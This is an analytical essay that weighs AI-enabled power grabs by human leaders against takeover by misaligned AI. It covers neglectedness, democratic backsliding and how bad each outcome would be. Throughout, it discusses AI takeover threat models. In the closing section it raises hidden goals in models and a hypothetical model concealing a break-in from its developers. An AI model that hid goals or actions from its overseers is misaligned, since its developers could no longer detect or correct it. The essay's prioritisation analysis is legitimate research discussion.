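Few people work on AI-enabled power concentration. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen, not all of them full-time, and as of September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. The EuroSafeAI post puts the number working full-time at perhaps a dozen, while leading AI companies employ whole teams to work on alignment. A staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving commented on *New 80k problem profile*, a post by Davidson's co-author Hadshar, that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover. The commenter doubted whether the traditional focus on misalignment had held up, and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on power concentration by 2027.

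These counts leave out judges, election lawyers, journalists and the many others who already try to stop leaders from grabbing power. If their work also makes an AI-enabled coup harder, the field is less neglected than it looks. The counts are more accurate if a coup would bypass courts and elections.

Newcomers also can't always help with a neglected problem. The Coefficient commenter expected "rough going for the first 50 people", and 80,000 Hours advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. Detailed public work on how to seize power could give plotters ideas. If everyone suspects everyone else of plotting, some leaders may try to strike first.

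*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong post by a little-known writer, goes further than Davidson. It argues that concentration of power happens faster than misalignment, is supported by better evidence and occurs in more scenarios, including those in which alignment succeeds. Its simulation suggests that the chance to intervene closes around 2027, and it gives the current path a more than 50 percent chance of ending in stable autocracy. The point about scenarios is a good one. The date and the probability are much less convincing, because about half of past episodes of autocratization reversed and no government has yet used AI to make itself impossible to remove. The post itself predicts that parts of it will prove wrong.

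### Present backsliding first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that if it does, harms such as democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and inequality would matter far more than the catastrophes other researchers fear. If the most capable AI takes decades to reach armies and power stations, people will have time to address the risk of an AI takeover later, but they won't get back the democracies that fail in the meantime.

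The harm is also certain. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* notes that repressive regimes already cause severe harm and death. Feldstein and Joshi write that AI gives the leaders of such regimes advantages in scale, speed and efficiency. Unlike people who study superintelligence, people who defend courts and elections can see within a few years whether their methods work.

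The speed of backsliding supports this position too. In V-Dem's data, countries that recovered had halted the decline about four years after it began, and recoveries became very rare after ten years. Work on a country that started to decline in 2023 therefore can't wait until 2033. This work would also help later if nonplus is right that most of the risk of extreme power concentration involves a head of government. A president who has already captured the courts will find it easier to buy soldiers that obey only the president.

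However, ordinary backsliding is usually less severe, since voters or a revolt can still remove the ruler, and many more people already work to prevent it. Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI never improved beyond its current level, extreme concentration of power wouldn't be a great worry, although moderate concentration would. On that view, anyone who puts backsliding first is betting either that AI progress will be slow or that strong institutions are also the best defence if it is fast. The forecasts and measurements of 2026 make slow progress look less likely than it did in 2025, so the argument about institutions is the stronger reason to put backsliding first.

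### Refusing to rank

Hadshar reports that some people don't find the distinction between human and AI takeover very meaningful. They say most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, and it might be unclear at the time who was in charge. Even if it became clear later, they say, most of the value of the future would be lost whether people or AI had taken over. The working notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* similarly discuss the risk from AI as one form of power concentration.

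Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people permanently lose their influence without a coup or an AI revolt. This is another reason not to rank the two risks, because someone who funded only work against plotters and rogue systems would leave this scenario unaddressed.

The practical argument against spending a year debating which risk ranks higher is that much of the work addresses both. For example, audits can find both planted loyalties and accidental goals. If 70 percent of a funder's budget goes to measures that people on every side support, the ranking affects only the other 30 percent.

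But the measures sometimes conflict. In Cotra's example, keeping several AI companies at the same level would stop any one of them from becoming too powerful, but the closer race would leave each with less time for alignment. A government should therefore accept a bigger lead for one company if it worries mainly about misalignment, but not if it worries mainly about coups. Cotra would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally. That would reduce the advantage of a company's leaders, but it wouldn't entirely remove the conflict, because it would also put powerful models in more hands. Individuals also have to choose what to work on, since someone who is good at constitutional law can't keep switching between that and machine learning.

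### Whether rule by a few people would be better

How bad each outcome would be depends partly on whose interests count. For people alive today, the main difference is the risk of extinction. A misaligned AI might kill everyone because they were in its way, whereas a human ruler would probably want some other people around. But most people could still die under a human ruler. Hadshar worries that if AI did all the work, people without wages might starve, and points out that rich countries already let people in poor ones starve even though preventing it would cost them little. At the other extreme, everyone might live comfortably on state handouts without any say in politics.

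Cruelty is a stronger reason to fear human rulers. An AI whose goal was to build as many computers as possible would have no particular reason to make anyone suffer, whereas a person might do so out of hatred. 80,000 Hours argues that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers may turn bad once nobody can remove them. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. But dictators often torture and censor people to stay in power. A ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to do this, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

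Someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering could consider authoritarian human rule the greater danger, even if an AI takeover were more likely to kill everyone. That view assumes the AI would be indifferent to people, and nobody knows what goals a misaligned AI would have.

An AI-backed dictatorship might be as permanent as a takeover by rogue AI. Dictators die, but one with loyal AI could order it to enforce their values forever. The ruler could still have a change of heart before giving that order, or could leave successors free to decide for themselves. A misaligned AI's goals might also change, but people would have little reason to expect the change to favour them.

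The chance of later reform is probably the best argument that human rule would be less bad. Another commenter on Hadshar's post was unusually optimistic about reform, because most people gain less and less from each additional luxury. A ruler who owned the resources of many stars would soon run out of selfish uses for them, and might then use the rest to help other people, even with only a slight concern for them. If the economy grew a millionfold and the ruler gave away a thousandth of it, other people would share a thousand times what the whole world produces today.

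That reasoning works for a ruler who wants comfort, but less well for one who wants status, revenge or the victory of an ideology, because those desires may never be satisfied and some require other people to have less. The commenter's evidence is about most people, and people who seize power are unlikely to be typical.

The number of rulers matters too. Hadshar mentions the argument that a single dictator might be very idiosyncratic, or might never think hard about morality, and so waste most of the value of the future. If one person in five would reconsider their values after gaining power, a lone ruler would have a 20 percent chance of doing so, while a group of 25 independent people would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one who did. In practice, the group's members would probably share a background and many opinions, and one reformer might fail to persuade the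 other 24. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* finds both costs and benefits in having more value systems among the powerful. One benefit is moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them.

Disagreements about severity may affect priorities less than they seem to. Suppose rule by a few people would destroy 60 percent of the future's value, and rule by misaligned AI would destroy 95 percent. AI takeover would then be about 1.6 times as bad, and the two risks could easily differ by more than that in how neglected or tractable they are. The exception is a future so cruel that it would be worse than extinction, because even a small chance of it could outweigh everything else.

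### Findings that would change the ranking

Better tests for hidden goals would change minds on several sides. If auditors who didn't know what to look for could reliably find such goals in the most capable models, and developers could remove them, AI takeover would become less likely, and the world that nonplus assumes would become more likely. People who put misalignment first would then have good reason to shift effort towards preventing human power grabs. Evidence in the other direction would be a model that hid a break-in from its developers and pursued the same unwanted aim across many unrelated tasks. That would be a serious change from the four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which it found no attempt at concealment.

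The probability that a company leader seizes power depends on how far ahead one company can get. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI accelerated its own development, a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in ability, which would make the higher end of the AI Futures Project's range more plausible. The lower end would be more plausible if rivals kept up through the acceleration. For heads of government, military contracts would be better evidence. The estimate would rise if an army bought autonomous weapons without settling whether they obey the law or the commander, and fall if there were an independently verified rule that the law takes priority.

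The case for prioritizing current democratic backsliding would be stronger if AI made little progress for two or three years, or if evidence showed that democracies break down sooner after their governments install AI surveillance. Full automation of AI research by 2028 would weaken that case, except for work that protects the courts and legislatures most likely to oversee AI.

The more the work on the two dangers overlaps, the less people need to rank them. Researchers could measure the overlap fairly cheaply by asking specialists in misalignment and specialists in power grabs to pick the best 20 measures from the same list of 100. If 15 appeared on both lists, funders could pay for those first and argue about the rest later, but if only three did, they would have to decide now which danger to reduce.
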